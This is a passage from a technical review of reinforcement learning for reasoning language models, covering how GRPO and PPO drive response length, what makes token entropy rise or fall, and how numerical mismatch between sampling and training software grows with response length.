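Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff*, extended the count to the other tokens. Where the policy could have stopped, making any other token more likely makes stopping less likely. A response of |o| tokens that ended normally contains |o| − 1 ordinary tokens and one stop token. Adding up the advantages of the ordinary tokens and subtracting those of the stop tokens gives the group's net push towards length:

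Φ = Σᵢ Aᵢ(|oᵢ| − 1) − Σᵢ Aᵢ = Σᵢ Aᵢ|oᵢ| = N s (L₊ − L₋)

Here N is the group size, s is the standard deviation of the rewards, and L₊ and L₋ are the mean lengths of the group's correct and wrong responses. The push, Φ, is positive only if the correct responses are longer on average. In the earlier example of four responses, the correct ones average 750 tokens and the wrong ones 2,250, so Φ is 4 × 0.5 × (750 − 2,250) = −3,000. The update favours shorter responses even though it lowers the probability of stopping at the end of both wrong ones.

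The count is crude because it treats all ordinary tokens alike, even though the policy has almost no chance of stopping in the middle of a sentence. But a simpler calculation gives the same expression. If an update multiplies the probability of each response by 1 + ηAᵢ, where η is a small step size, the mean length changes by η times the average of Aᵢ|oᵢ|, which is ηΦ/N.

Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever relation between correctness and length is present in the policy's samples, and that responses can't gain reward through length alone. Their calculation gives every token in a group the same weight, so the conclusion doesn't extend to sample-level averaging, or to runs where clipping removes more responses of one kind than the other.

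Truncated responses contain no stop token, so a negative advantage lowers the probability of only their ordinary tokens. These responses nearly always score 0, and Han and colleagues note that GRPO therefore discourages excessive length by penalizing them. Leaving truncated responses out of the loss, as DAPO does, removes this penalty.

### Problems the model never solves

Fatemi and colleagues tested what happens without any correct responses by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve even with extensive sampling. They used PPO with a 20,000-token limit. Every response received −0.5, their reward for a boxed but wrong answer. The responses grew longer as the loss fell, which the researchers consider direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth.

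The link between loss and length is partly built into PPO's formula. PPO's λ setting controls how far the final reward spreads back through the response. If we ignore errors in the value model, a token k places before the end receives λᵏ times the final penalty. With the λ of 0.95 used here, the stop token gets the full penalty and a token 100 places earlier gets 0.6% of it. The penalties add up to about 20 times the final penalty however long the response is, and the software then divides that total by the length. Doubling the length therefore halves the loss, so the two curves would move together whatever had caused the responses to grow.

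Still, the stop token should matter in PPO. It carries about a twentieth of the total penalty, compared with 1/4,000 in a GRPO response of 4,000 tokens, and here no correct response raised its probability again. A perfect value model would have predicted the reward of −0.5 and left no penalty. Fatemi and colleagues argue that in practice the value model's estimate settles somewhere between zero and the true reward, so some penalty remains.

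With GRPO, by contrast, the same model's responses to four such problems quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. All responses scored 0, so every advantage was zero, the theorem did not apply, and only the KL penalty affected the model's updates. The researchers suggest that short responses receive a smaller KL penalty than long ones.

This explanation is incomplete because the policy is identical to the reference copy when training starts, so the KL penalty and its gradient are both zero. Something else must have moved the policy first. One possible cause is the optimizer, Adam, which rescales gradients and can turn tiny numerical errors into steps of normal size, but the experiment doesn't test this.

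The GRPO result limits how much of the growth in length the stop-token argument can explain, because a wrong response can lower the stopping probability only if another response in its group is correct. Many training problems don't produce such a mix of right and wrong responses. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in DeepScaleR-40K, a widely used set of mathematics questions. The eight responses were all right or all wrong for 53% of the problems. The share was 73% in OpenThought-114K.

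### Training on only right or only wrong responses

Another way to remove the counterweight is to compute GRPO's advantages as usual and then discard one kind of response. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) did this in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the number puzzle Countdown. They gave a reward of 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and another 0.9 if the answer was correct.

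The team had noticed that responses grew faster when it divided the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Early in training, the model solved almost no problems, so rewards were 0 or 0.1. If half a group earned 0.1, the standard deviation was 0.05, and dividing by it made the advantages 20 times larger. The team then ran training with only the positive advantages and again with only the negative ones, keeping the division in both runs. Length rose to a high peak and the reward stalled in the negative-only run, as in the full run. In the positive-only run, length behaved as it did without the division.

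Park and colleagues conclude that negative updates alone caused the early growth, by lowering the probability of the stop token that normally follows the closing answer tag. Once that probability had fallen far enough, the model tended to keep writing after giving its answer. This is the clearest evidence for the stop-token effect, because text after the answer can't be useful reasoning. However, it comes from a small model early in training, when the negative advantages mostly penalized bad formatting.

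Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found the same pattern in a model that already reasoned at length. Training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on correct responses alone made its responses steadily shorter, and training on wrong ones alone made them longer. Accuracy fell in both runs, while training on correct and wrong responses together improved the reward.

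The effect on accuracy depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Math improved when trained on only correct or only wrong responses, though less than with both. Qwen3-8B-Base, when trained on only correct responses, learned to guess answers without working through the problem, and its reward fell sharply before recovering. When it was trained on only wrong responses, its reward fluctuated and it eventually produced garbled characters. Lowering the probability of a wrong token redistributes that probability among all the alternatives, sensible or not, which also affects entropy.

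Tang and colleagues kept both correct and wrong responses but changed their relative weight, multiplying the advantages of one kind by factors from 0.2 to 5 while training Qwen2.5-7B-Math. Weighting wrong responses more heavily made answers longer and slowed the gains in reward. Validation results were best when wrong responses had twice the weight of correct ones, so some of the extra length accompanied better performance.

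Mu and colleagues ran a similar comparison and measured how much accuracy each model lost when they cut the maximum length in testing from 32,768 tokens to 8,192. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024 with the full limit and, in brackets, the points lost under the shorter one.

| Responses used in training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.8 (−9.6) | 55.3 (−16.0) |
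| Right and wrong | 36.4 (−4.3) | 54.4 (−2.8) |
| Only wrong | 35.0 (−5.3) | 54.9 (−3.9) |
| Only right | 34.0 (−3.8) | 49.2 (−1.3) |

The models trained only on wrong responses lost more points than those trained only on right ones, which suggests that they needed longer answers. The researchers then repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter runs with Dr. GRPO's loss, which doesn't divide by length. Scores dropped by 4.9 points for the model trained only on wrong responses and 3.7 for the one trained only on right ones. The difference is small, but it is in the same direction on AMC23, another competition benchmark. Negative updates therefore seem to favour longer answers even without the bias from dividing by length.

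Both kinds of training made the models less dependent on long responses. All runs truncated responses at 8,192 tokens and counted truncated responses as wrong. Training on wrong responses alone therefore also penalized responses that didn't finish within the limit, which may explain why it didn't make the models more dependent on long responses.

The 7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy when Mu and colleagues trained it on wrong responses alone, but it deteriorated in Tang and colleagues' run. Mu and colleagues tested the checkpoint with the best validation score, while Tang and colleagues followed the whole run, so damage after that checkpoint would show only in Tang and colleagues' results.

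In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with two versions of a simpler method than GRPO. The first only raises the probability of correct responses, while the second also lowers the probability of wrong ones, giving both kinds equal weight. With the first version, correct answers stayed roughly the same length, and wrong answers remained about as long as correct ones. With the second, as with GRPO, wrong answers at first became shorter and then much longer, while correct answers grew only slightly.

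Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to spreading the advantage evenly over the tokens and dividing by length. A lower stopping probability would also cause it, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations. Some of the growth may also come from a change in which puzzles the model got wrong. There were fewer wrong answers as the model learned, and those that remained probably came from harder puzzles, which tend to draw longer responses.

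### How difficulty changes length

Harder problems produce more wrong responses, so both the stop-token effect and the bias from averaging should make answers longer. Xiao, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning*, using the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. They sorted the problems in the Geometry 3K dataset by how often the model solved them in eight attempts. GRPO training on only the hard problems, which the model solved at most a quarter of the time, made responses significantly longer but barely improved accuracy. Training on only the easy problems, which it solved at least three quarters of the time, made responses shorter and improved accuracy.

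But Fatemi and colleagues found that responses became shorter even on hard problems. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. With both PPO and GRPO, accuracy rose and responses became shorter on all three sets.

The hardest of these sets would have counted as hard in Xiao and colleagues' experiment. The results may differ because a model can master four problems by practising them repeatedly, whereas accuracy hardly moved on the hard geometry problems. If so, length depends less on how hard a problem is at the start than on whether the model learns to solve it. This fits Fatemi and colleagues' proposal to shorten a model's answers by training it first on hard problems and then on ones it sometimes solves.

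Harder problems can also raise the average response length in training without any change in the policy. Some recipes discard groups in which every response is correct, and these tend to come from easy problems with short answers. *NGRPO* (2025) reports longer training responses for DAPO and for its own method, which both discard such groups, and attributes the extra length to the harder problems that remain. In evaluation, where nothing is discarded, DAPO's responses became steadily shorter, so the training curve alone would have been misleading about the direction of change.

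In *DLER* (2025), prompts whose 16 responses all scored 0 had much longer responses than prompts whose 16 all scored 1. But many of the all-zero prompts failed because every response exceeded the target length, so they may have counted as hard only because that target was low.

### Why longer wrong answers don't show that length causes errors

These are the mean lengths, in tokens, behind the gap that Fatemi and colleagues found between correct and wrong responses:

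| Model | MATH500, correct | MATH500, wrong | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,518 | 11,519 | 7,462 | 14,269 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3,204 | 10,436 | 6,953 | 14,576 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 477 | 815 | 779 | 989 |
| Phi-4 | 529 | 1,107 | 932 | 1,333 |

Each average mixes easy and hard problems, and difficulty affects response length even among correct responses. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's correct responses are more than twice as long on AIME as on the easier MATH500.

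Differences in problem difficulty alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time, always using 3,000 tokens, and a hard problem 10% of the time, always using 12,000. If it answers each problem the same number of times, its correct responses average 3,900 tokens and its wrong ones 11,100, even though correct and wrong responses to the same problem are equally long.

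GRPO compares responses only within a group, so in this example Φ would be zero for both problems. The strength of GRPO's push towards shorter answers depends on the gap between correct and wrong responses to the same problem, which the gaps in the table don't measure.

Errors can also make responses longer. A model that goes wrong may keep trying new approaches or repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Mu and colleagues cite earlier work in which most overlong responses were either wrong or endlessly repetitive.

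A better test is to change the length directly. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL with an extra reward for longer correct responses in one run and for shorter correct responses in another. This changed response length a great deal but accuracy only a little.

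## What makes token entropy rise or fall

Entropy falls when training makes already likely tokens more likely, and rises when it moves probability towards unlikely ones. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) gives a formula for this, adapted from a derivation by Jiacai Liu. Entropy falls in most GRPO runs because the tokens a policy prefers usually have higher advantages. It can rise when the upper clipping limit is looser or when the policy trains only on wrong responses.

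### The covariance law

The network gives each token v a score z(v), called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σᵤ exp(z(u))

Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount Δz(v). To first order, the log-probability changes by

Δ ln p(v) = Δz(v) − E[Δz]

where E is the average over tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The average drops out because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were. The probability itself changes by Δp(v) = p(v)(Δz(v) − E[Δz]). Since H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v), the entropy changes by

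ΔH ≈ −Σ Δp(v) ln p(v) − Σ Δp(v)

The second sum is zero because the probabilities still add up to 1. Inserting Δp(v) into the first sum gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(v)(Δz(v) − E[Δz]) ln p(v) = −Cov(ln p, Δz)

Entropy falls when likely tokens get above-average increases in their logits, which makes the covariance positive, and rises when unlikely tokens get those increases, which makes it negative.

The advantage enters through Δz. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, write out the change for a single sample. If the policy samples token v in a response with advantage A, a gradient step of size η changes the logits by

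Δz(v) = ηA(1 − p(v)) for the sampled token

Δz(u) = −ηA p(u) for every other token u

Averaged over the tokens that the policy might sample, the change is Δz(v) = η p(v)(A(v) − Ā). Here A(v) is the average advantage of responses that continue with v, and Ā is the average over all tokens. Cui and colleagues take Ā to be zero, which gives their law:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(ln p, p·A)

They also give a version for natural policy gradient, which measures step size by how far the distribution moves. This removes the factor p, leaving −η Cov(ln p, A). Both versions treat the logits in each context as separate parameters, but in a real network all contexts share weights, so an update in one context also changes probabilities in others.

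### Four cases with three tokens

Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, so the entropy is 0.613 nats. The table shows the effect of applying the single-sample rule with a step of η|A| = 0.5, first to the most likely token and then to the least likely.

| Sampled token | Advantage | Probabilities after the update | Entropy (nats) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
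| Common (0.80) | Positive | 0.825, 0.130, 0.045 | 0.565 | −0.048 |
| Common (0.80) | Negative | 0.773, 0.173, 0.055 | 0.661 | +0.049 |
| Rare (0.05) | Positive | 0.710, 0.184, 0.106 | 0.793 | +0.181 |
| Rare (0.05) | Negative | 0.861, 0.117, 0.022 | 0.465 | −0.148 |

Rewarding a common token or penalizing a rare one lowers entropy, while penalizing a common token or rewarding a rare one raises it. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) sort all tokens into these four cases in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*. They count a token as common if its probability exceeds e^(−H), where H is the entropy. In this example, that threshold is 0.54.

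Sampling the rare token changes entropy three or four times as much as sampling the common one, but the policy samples the common token 16 times as often. If all three tokens had the same positive advantage, the average change would be the sum of 80% of −0.048 (common), 15% of +0.188 (middle) and 5% of +0.181 (rare). These nearly cancel, leaving −0.001. For entropy to fall, the common tokens must therefore have higher advantages than the rare ones, in addition to being sampled more often.

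### Why entropy usually falls

High-probability tokens usually have higher advantages. The model has already learned much about which continuations are sensible before GRPO starts, so its high-probability tokens lead to correct answers more often than its low-probability ones. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch. It started large, then settled at a lower but still positive level as the fall in entropy slowed. It was higher for easy prompts, where the model was usually right, than for hard ones.

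Most of the fall in entropy comes early in training. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters for 2,400 steps each, without a KL penalty or any other measure to keep entropy up. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%.

The policy also grows more certain of its wrong answers. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH problems with GRPO. After 240 steps, the model's average confidence in the tokens it wrote was close to 100% in both correct and incorrect responses. Jin and colleagues compared log-probabilities before and after GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correct and incorrect responses both became more probable and the gap between them narrowed, most in the runs that lost the most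 entropy.

The law explains the direction of change better than it predicts individual steps. Cui and colleagues found that the curves of covariance and entropy loss had similar shapes, but they treated each complete response as a single action. Jin and colleagues recorded the covariance token by token in five runs and found only weak rank correlations with the change in entropy, even with one update per batch. Hao and colleagues got rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08 on three Qwen models. Their own per-token estimate, which accounts for clipping, reached 0.61 to 0.72.

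Jin and colleagues suspect the optimizer. The law assumes plain gradient steps, while developers train language models with AdamW, which rescales those steps. The rescaling affects only the second half of the derivation. The formula −Cov(ln p, Δz) holds for small changes in the logits, whatever caused them, but AdamW and shared weights break the assumption that each logit moves in proportion to p·A. The logged average also changes when the policy starts to visit different contexts, which the law does not account for.

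### The relation between entropy and accuracy

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy R on held-out problems followed entropy closely:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(H) is the effective number of choices per token, accuracy rises linearly as that number falls towards 1. If entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.1 nats, exp(H) falls from 1.82 to 1.11 and accuracy rises by 0.72a. Losing the remaining 0.1 nats can add only another 0.11a. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches b − a, which Cui and colleagues call the ceiling.

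A curve fitted to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs predicted the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. GRPO and two other training methods, RLOO and PRIME, gave the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving once it has none left. The fit alone doesn't establish this, because both curves change quickly at first and then level off. A formula with two free constants could fit them well even if neither change caused the other. Cui and colleagues also say the relation may not be universal, because runs with other models or with data from other policies have shown different patterns.

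Jin and colleagues found that a model can improve without its entropy falling. They used an adaptive entropy bonus to hold Qwen2.5-Math-7B near 0.366 nats, its entropy before training. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, to 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for plain GRPO, whose entropy collapsed. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy also varied by task. It was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, +0.42 on AIME 2024 and +0.63 on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

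### How clipping moves entropy

Clipping affects entropy even when the rewards carry no information. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Both effects depend on the policy being nearly certain of most tokens. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 in 78% of contexts at the start and in 92% after 360 steps.

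With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.9 can never reach the upper clipping limit, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012. The upper limit therefore acts on rare tokens in correct responses, and raising their probability increases entropy.

The lower limit also acts mainly on rare tokens, because they reach it after a smaller change in logit. A token with probability 0.01 falls to 0.008 when its logit drops by about 0.22 relative to the others, while a token at 0.9 needs a drop of about 1.25 to fall to 0.72. By protecting rare tokens in wrong responses, the limit keeps entropy from falling further. Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and confirmed that clipping mainly affected low-probability tokens.

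Park, Kim and colleagues first tested this with random rewards, which make the advantages independent of what the policy wrote. The covariance is then zero on average, and only clipping can push entropy in a consistent direction. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with different clipping limits, running each setting three times. Entropy fell when both limits were 0.2, so the upper limit had the stronger effect. Entropy rose when they removed the upper limit and kept the lower one. Random rewards with standard clipping also lowered entropy in Llama and Olmo models. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a freshly initialized model, which spreads its probability almost evenly.

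When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on mathematics with true rewards, removing the upper clipping limit again left entropy higher than with standard clipping, and removing the lower limit left it lower. But entropy fell even without the upper limit, because true rewards themselves lower it. Loosening the upper limit therefore does not guarantee that entropy will rise.

The proofs assume plain gradient steps and separate logits for each context, so Park, Kim and colleagues also checked the effect with AdamW. They made four copies of a partly trained Qwen2.5-3B and its optimizer state, then changed only the clipping in the next update. Turning on the lower limit raised entropy by about 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats, and turning on the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015 nats. Both changes have the predicted sign, and they are small because they come from a single update.

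These results conflict with part of Zhou and colleagues' explanation for growing confidence. They argue that clipping lets the probabilities of tokens in correct responses keep rising, while the probabilities of tokens in wrong responses stop falling at the lower limit. If stopping that fall made the policy more certain, removing the lower limit should have raised entropy, but it lowered entropy in Park, Kim and colleagues' runs.

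Clipping also affected how many problems the policy could solve. Park, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct three times with each clipping setting and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem. The model solved 58.5% of problems at least once when trained without the upper limit, 53.5% with standard clipping and 50.2% without the lower limit. Removing the upper limit hardly changed the share of single attempts that succeeded (38.2% against 38.0%), so the extra entropy made the attempts more varied but no more accurate on average.

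### What *Revisiting Entropy* isolates

Jin and colleagues made the broadest comparison of what raises or lowers entropy within one setup. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's 17,000 problems, with 256 prompts per batch, 16 responses to each prompt, token-level loss and no KL penalty. They varied the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the training data. The table gives the final entropy, the average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, and the average accuracy on LiveCodeBench and IF-Eval.

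| Run | Final entropy (nats) | Mathematics (%) | Other tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1 update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 19.0 |
| GRPO, 2 updates | 0.023 | 44.8 | 19.7 |
| GRPO, 4 updates | 0.018 | 45.0 | 21.1 |
| Upper ε raised to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 18.6 |
| Lower ε raised to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 19.8 |
| Lower ε reduced to 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 19.3 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 19.9 |
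| Only non-negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 19.6 |
| Only non-positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 18.7 |
| Reweighting, entropy-guided | 0.187 | 45.7 | 19.4 |

The clipping results agree with those of Park, Kim and colleagues. Raising the lower ε relaxes the lower limit and deepens the entropy collapse, while reducing it preserves some entropy. Removing both limits leaves more entropy than standard clipping, as expected if the upper limit has the stronger effect.

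More updates per batch amplify the existing trend in entropy. With four updates instead of one, entropy fell faster under standard clipping and rose faster when the upper ε was 0.28. The extra updates also raised the reward on the training problems, but accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks improved by less than one point.

Training on fewer problems also lowered entropy. With one update per batch, final entropy was 0.118 on the full set and 0.024 to 0.029 on 616 problems. Jin and colleagues also compared random subsets with subsets of the same size drawn from a few clusters of similar problems. The clustered subsets ended with lower entropy in four of five comparisons, but never by more than 0.02 nats, so most of the effect came from the size of the dataset. Training on the clustered set of 616 problems still gave 45.1% on mathematics, slightly more than training on the full set.

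### Positive advantages and entropy collapse

Jin and colleagues conclude that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of entropy collapse. Their clearest evidence is that entropy ended at 0.015 nats in a run that used only positive advantages and at 0.884 nats in a run that used only negative ones. Hao and colleagues similarly found that training on only correct responses quickly collapsed entropy, while training on only wrong ones kept it high.

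Both groups explain this by saying that the policy samples likely tokens most often, so positive updates mainly strengthen them and negative updates mainly weaken them. But in the three-token example, frequent sampling alone has almost no average effect, because rare tokens move further each time the policy samples them.

There is a more general reason to doubt the explanation. On any one prompt, rewards of 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones are each exactly 1 higher than rewards of 0 and −1. Adding a constant to every reward has no average effect on the policy, which is why GRPO can subtract a baseline. If an update could average over every possible response, both kinds of training would push the policy in the same direction.

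The opposite results must come from what this average leaves out. A batch usually contains only one sampled token for a given context, and these runs made four updates before drawing new samples. Positive-only training raises the probability of the sampled token, and negative-only training lowers it. Clipping adds to the difference because it acts on tokens whose probability is rising in the first case and falling in the second. The two kinds of training also weight prompts differently, since positive advantages are largest on hard prompts and negative ones on easy prompts. None of the experiments separates these causes.

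Jin and colleagues' remedy, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss on tokens with positive advantages by a weight λ between 0 and 1. In the version that worked best, λ starts at 0. After each step, it rises by 0.05 if entropy is at or above a target of 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 otherwise. Two other versions raise λ on a fixed schedule.

The method controls entropy well, with a final value of 0.187 nats, but has little effect on accuracy. Compared with GRPO at four updates, the average on mathematics rose from 45.0% to 45.7%, while the average on the other tasks fell from 21.1% to 19.4%. The score on LiveCodeBench fell from 12.4% to 6.9%. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of mathematics problems solved at least once rose from 71.3% to 73.2%.

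Across the table, final entropy varies by a factor of 60, but average mathematics accuracy stays between 42.2% and 45.7%. Another method that Jin and colleagues tested, which adds an entropy term to the advantage, scored 45.5% on mathematics even though its entropy collapsed to 0.017 nats. In this setup, at least, final entropy is a poor guide to how well the model solves problems.

### When entropy rises

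These are the conditions under which entropy rose, or ended well above its starting level:

| Condition | Model | Course of entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Upper ε of 0.28 (Jin and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rose from 0.37 before training to 0.54 |
| Only non-positive advantages (Jin and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ended at 0.88 |
| Entropy bonus with weight 0.002 (Jin and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rose continuously in later training |
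| Random rewards, no upper limit (Park, Kim and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Rose |
| GRPO-N (Yao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fell, then rose well above the base model's level |
| GSPO and GSPO-N (Yao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Fell, then rose |

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, GSPO, and versions of each that keep only the updates with negative advantages, called GRPO-N and GSPO-N. They used the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 1,024 prompts per batch. Entropy on the MATH test set collapsed under GRPO. Under the other three methods, it fell at first and then rose steadily, while accuracy stayed close to that of GRPO.

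In these runs, rising entropy coincided with a wider range of solutions. On AIME 2025, single attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time after GRPO, 9.5% after GRPO-N, 9.6% after GSPO and 10.2% after GSPO-N. With 256 attempts per problem, GRPO solved 14 of the 30 problems at least once (46.7%), no more than the untrained model, while GRPO-N solved 20 (66.7%) and GSPO solved 18 (60.0%). The benefit isn't consistent, since all four methods solved 73.3% of the AIME 2024 problems with 256 attempts.

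Yao and colleagues explain the late rise in entropy with a two-stage model. Early on, the policy mostly samples a familiar token that often leads to correct answers, and that token's probability, p, grows. As p nears 1, the factor 1 − p in the update approaches zero and growth slows. If the policy then samples a rarer token that succeeds even more often, the familiar token has the lower advantage and starts to lose probability. They demonstrate this in a simulation with three actions, where they set the rare action's reward higher than the familiar one's. The model doesn't explain why plain GRPO showed no late rise in the same experiment. They attribute GSPO's result to clipping whole responses, which they did not test separately.

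Negative updates can raise the probability of plausible alternatives more than that of implausible ones. In the second row of the three-token table, penalizing the common token raises the middle token's probability by 15% and the rare token's by 9%. This difference may be why GRPO-N could raise entropy without losing accuracy. But senseless alternatives also gain a little, which may be why one of Tang and colleagues' negative-only runs ended in garbled characters.

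Wrong responses can also raise entropy when the policy trains on correct ones alongside them. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), which studies models trained as agents, derives a condition for this. Responses to the same prompt resemble each other, so lowering the probability of a wrong one can also lower that of a correct one. If the gradients of the wrong responses are similar enough to those of the other responses, and sufficiently larger than those of the correct ones, every response in the group becomes less likely. The lost probability must go to responses the policy did not sample. Those are mostly less likely, so the covariance turns negative and the entropy of complete responses rises.

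Entropy also depends on how the loss is averaged. In DAPO's runs, it rose further under sample-level loss than under token-level loss. Entropy can also rise for reasons outside the objective, such as small numerical differences between the software that samples responses and the software that trains on them. These differences can set off an entropy explosion, in which entropy rises rapidly as probability spreads over tokens that make no sense.

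## Numerical differences between sampling and training grow with length

Training systems usually run two programs, one to sample responses and one to update the weights. Both load the same weights but compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, so the policy learns from responses that a slightly different policy produced. This training-inference mismatch adds up over the tokens of a response, so it affects long responses more. In some runs, the mismatch rises along with entropy around the time the reward collapses.

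### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round after each arithmetic operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. BF16, the usual 16-bit number format for this training, keeps eight significant binary digits, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 1s first gives 258.

Sampling software, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates one token at a time, while training software, such as FSDP or Megatron, processes all the tokens of a finished response in parallel. The two use different routines for the same mathematics and add numbers in different orders. Even a single program can give different results when the batch size changes, because the GPU splits up the sums differently.

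*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. On a competition problem, the sampling software generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers" by choosing its most likely token at each step. The training software gave nearly the same probabilities for most of these tokens. In the position of "that", however, it gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

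Unlikely tokens are especially sensitive to small differences between the probabilities computed in sampling and in training. A difference of 0.001 hardly matters if the two probabilities are 0.500 and 0.501, but if they are 0.001 and 0.002, one is double the other. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) argues that the problem gets worse as the model becomes more confident, because the alternatives to its preferred token then have very small probabilities.

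Mixture-of-experts models have larger mismatches. They send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts, and a tiny numerical difference can change which experts they use. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, ran a Qwen1.5 mixture-of-experts model through both sampling and training software. On average, the experts used at each position differed in 3.7 of the model's 24 layers. The log-probabilities from the two programs differed by more than 0.5 in 9.9% of comparisons, compared with 0.003% for a Qwen1.5 model without experts.

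### How the differences add up over a response

The training software computes the policy as π, and the sampling software computes it as μ. Training should follow the average of R ∇ log π(o) over responses o drawn from π, but the responses come from μ.

The ratio π(o)/μ(o) for a whole response is the product of its token ratios. If each token's log-probability is 0.001 higher under π than under μ, that product is e¹, or about 2.7, after 1,000 tokens and e⁴, or about 55, after 4,000. Differences that vary randomly in sign partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the length.

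### A jump in length before a collapse

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on about 13,000 of DAPO's mathematics problems. They sampled 16 responses to each of 64 prompts per batch, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They made one update per batch, so clipping never took effect, and they used no KL penalty.

Their advantages came from RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a close relative of GRPO. RLOO compares each response's reward with the mean of the other rewards in its group:

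A = R − (mean of the other N − 1 rewards) = N/(N − 1) × (R − group mean)

With 16 responses, this is GRPO's advantage without the division by the standard deviation, enlarged by 7%.

Mean response length jumped from about 1,000 to between 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, near step 110 for the 4B model and step 90 for the 8B model. Near step 300, the 4B model's validation accuracy collapsed and the mismatch between sampling and training rose sharply. Its gradients had also been growing. Zhang and colleagues take this growth as a sign of noise, since the useful part of the gradient should shrink as the model fits its training problems.

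The paper measures mismatch as the absolute difference between the two programs' log-probabilities for a whole response, averaged over the batch. The formula adds up the differences over tokens, so longer responses can score higher even if the mismatch per token stays the same. But the mismatch rose sharply almost 200 steps after length jumped, so the jump in length alone doesn't explain the timing.

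### The bound on the gradient error

Zhang and colleagues prove that the error in the average gradient is at most

‖g_actual − g‖ ≤ 2BΔT²

Here g is the gradient that training should follow, g_actual is the average gradient from the sampling software's responses, and T is the response length. The proof assumes that rewards are 0 or 1 and that the gradient of a single token's log-probability is never larger than B. It also assumes that, in every context, the two next-token distributions differ by at most Δ in total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Neither Δ nor B depends on length.

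The bound grows with the square of the length because the possible error increases with each position and is summed over all positions. Each token can add up to 2Δ to the difference between the two distributions over partial responses, so after t tokens they can differ by up to 2tΔ. The choice of the next token can add another 2Δ. The error at that position is therefore at most B(2Δ + 2tΔ), and summing over T positions gives BΔ(T² + T), which is at most 2BΔT². If responses grow from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, the bound rises about twelvefold.

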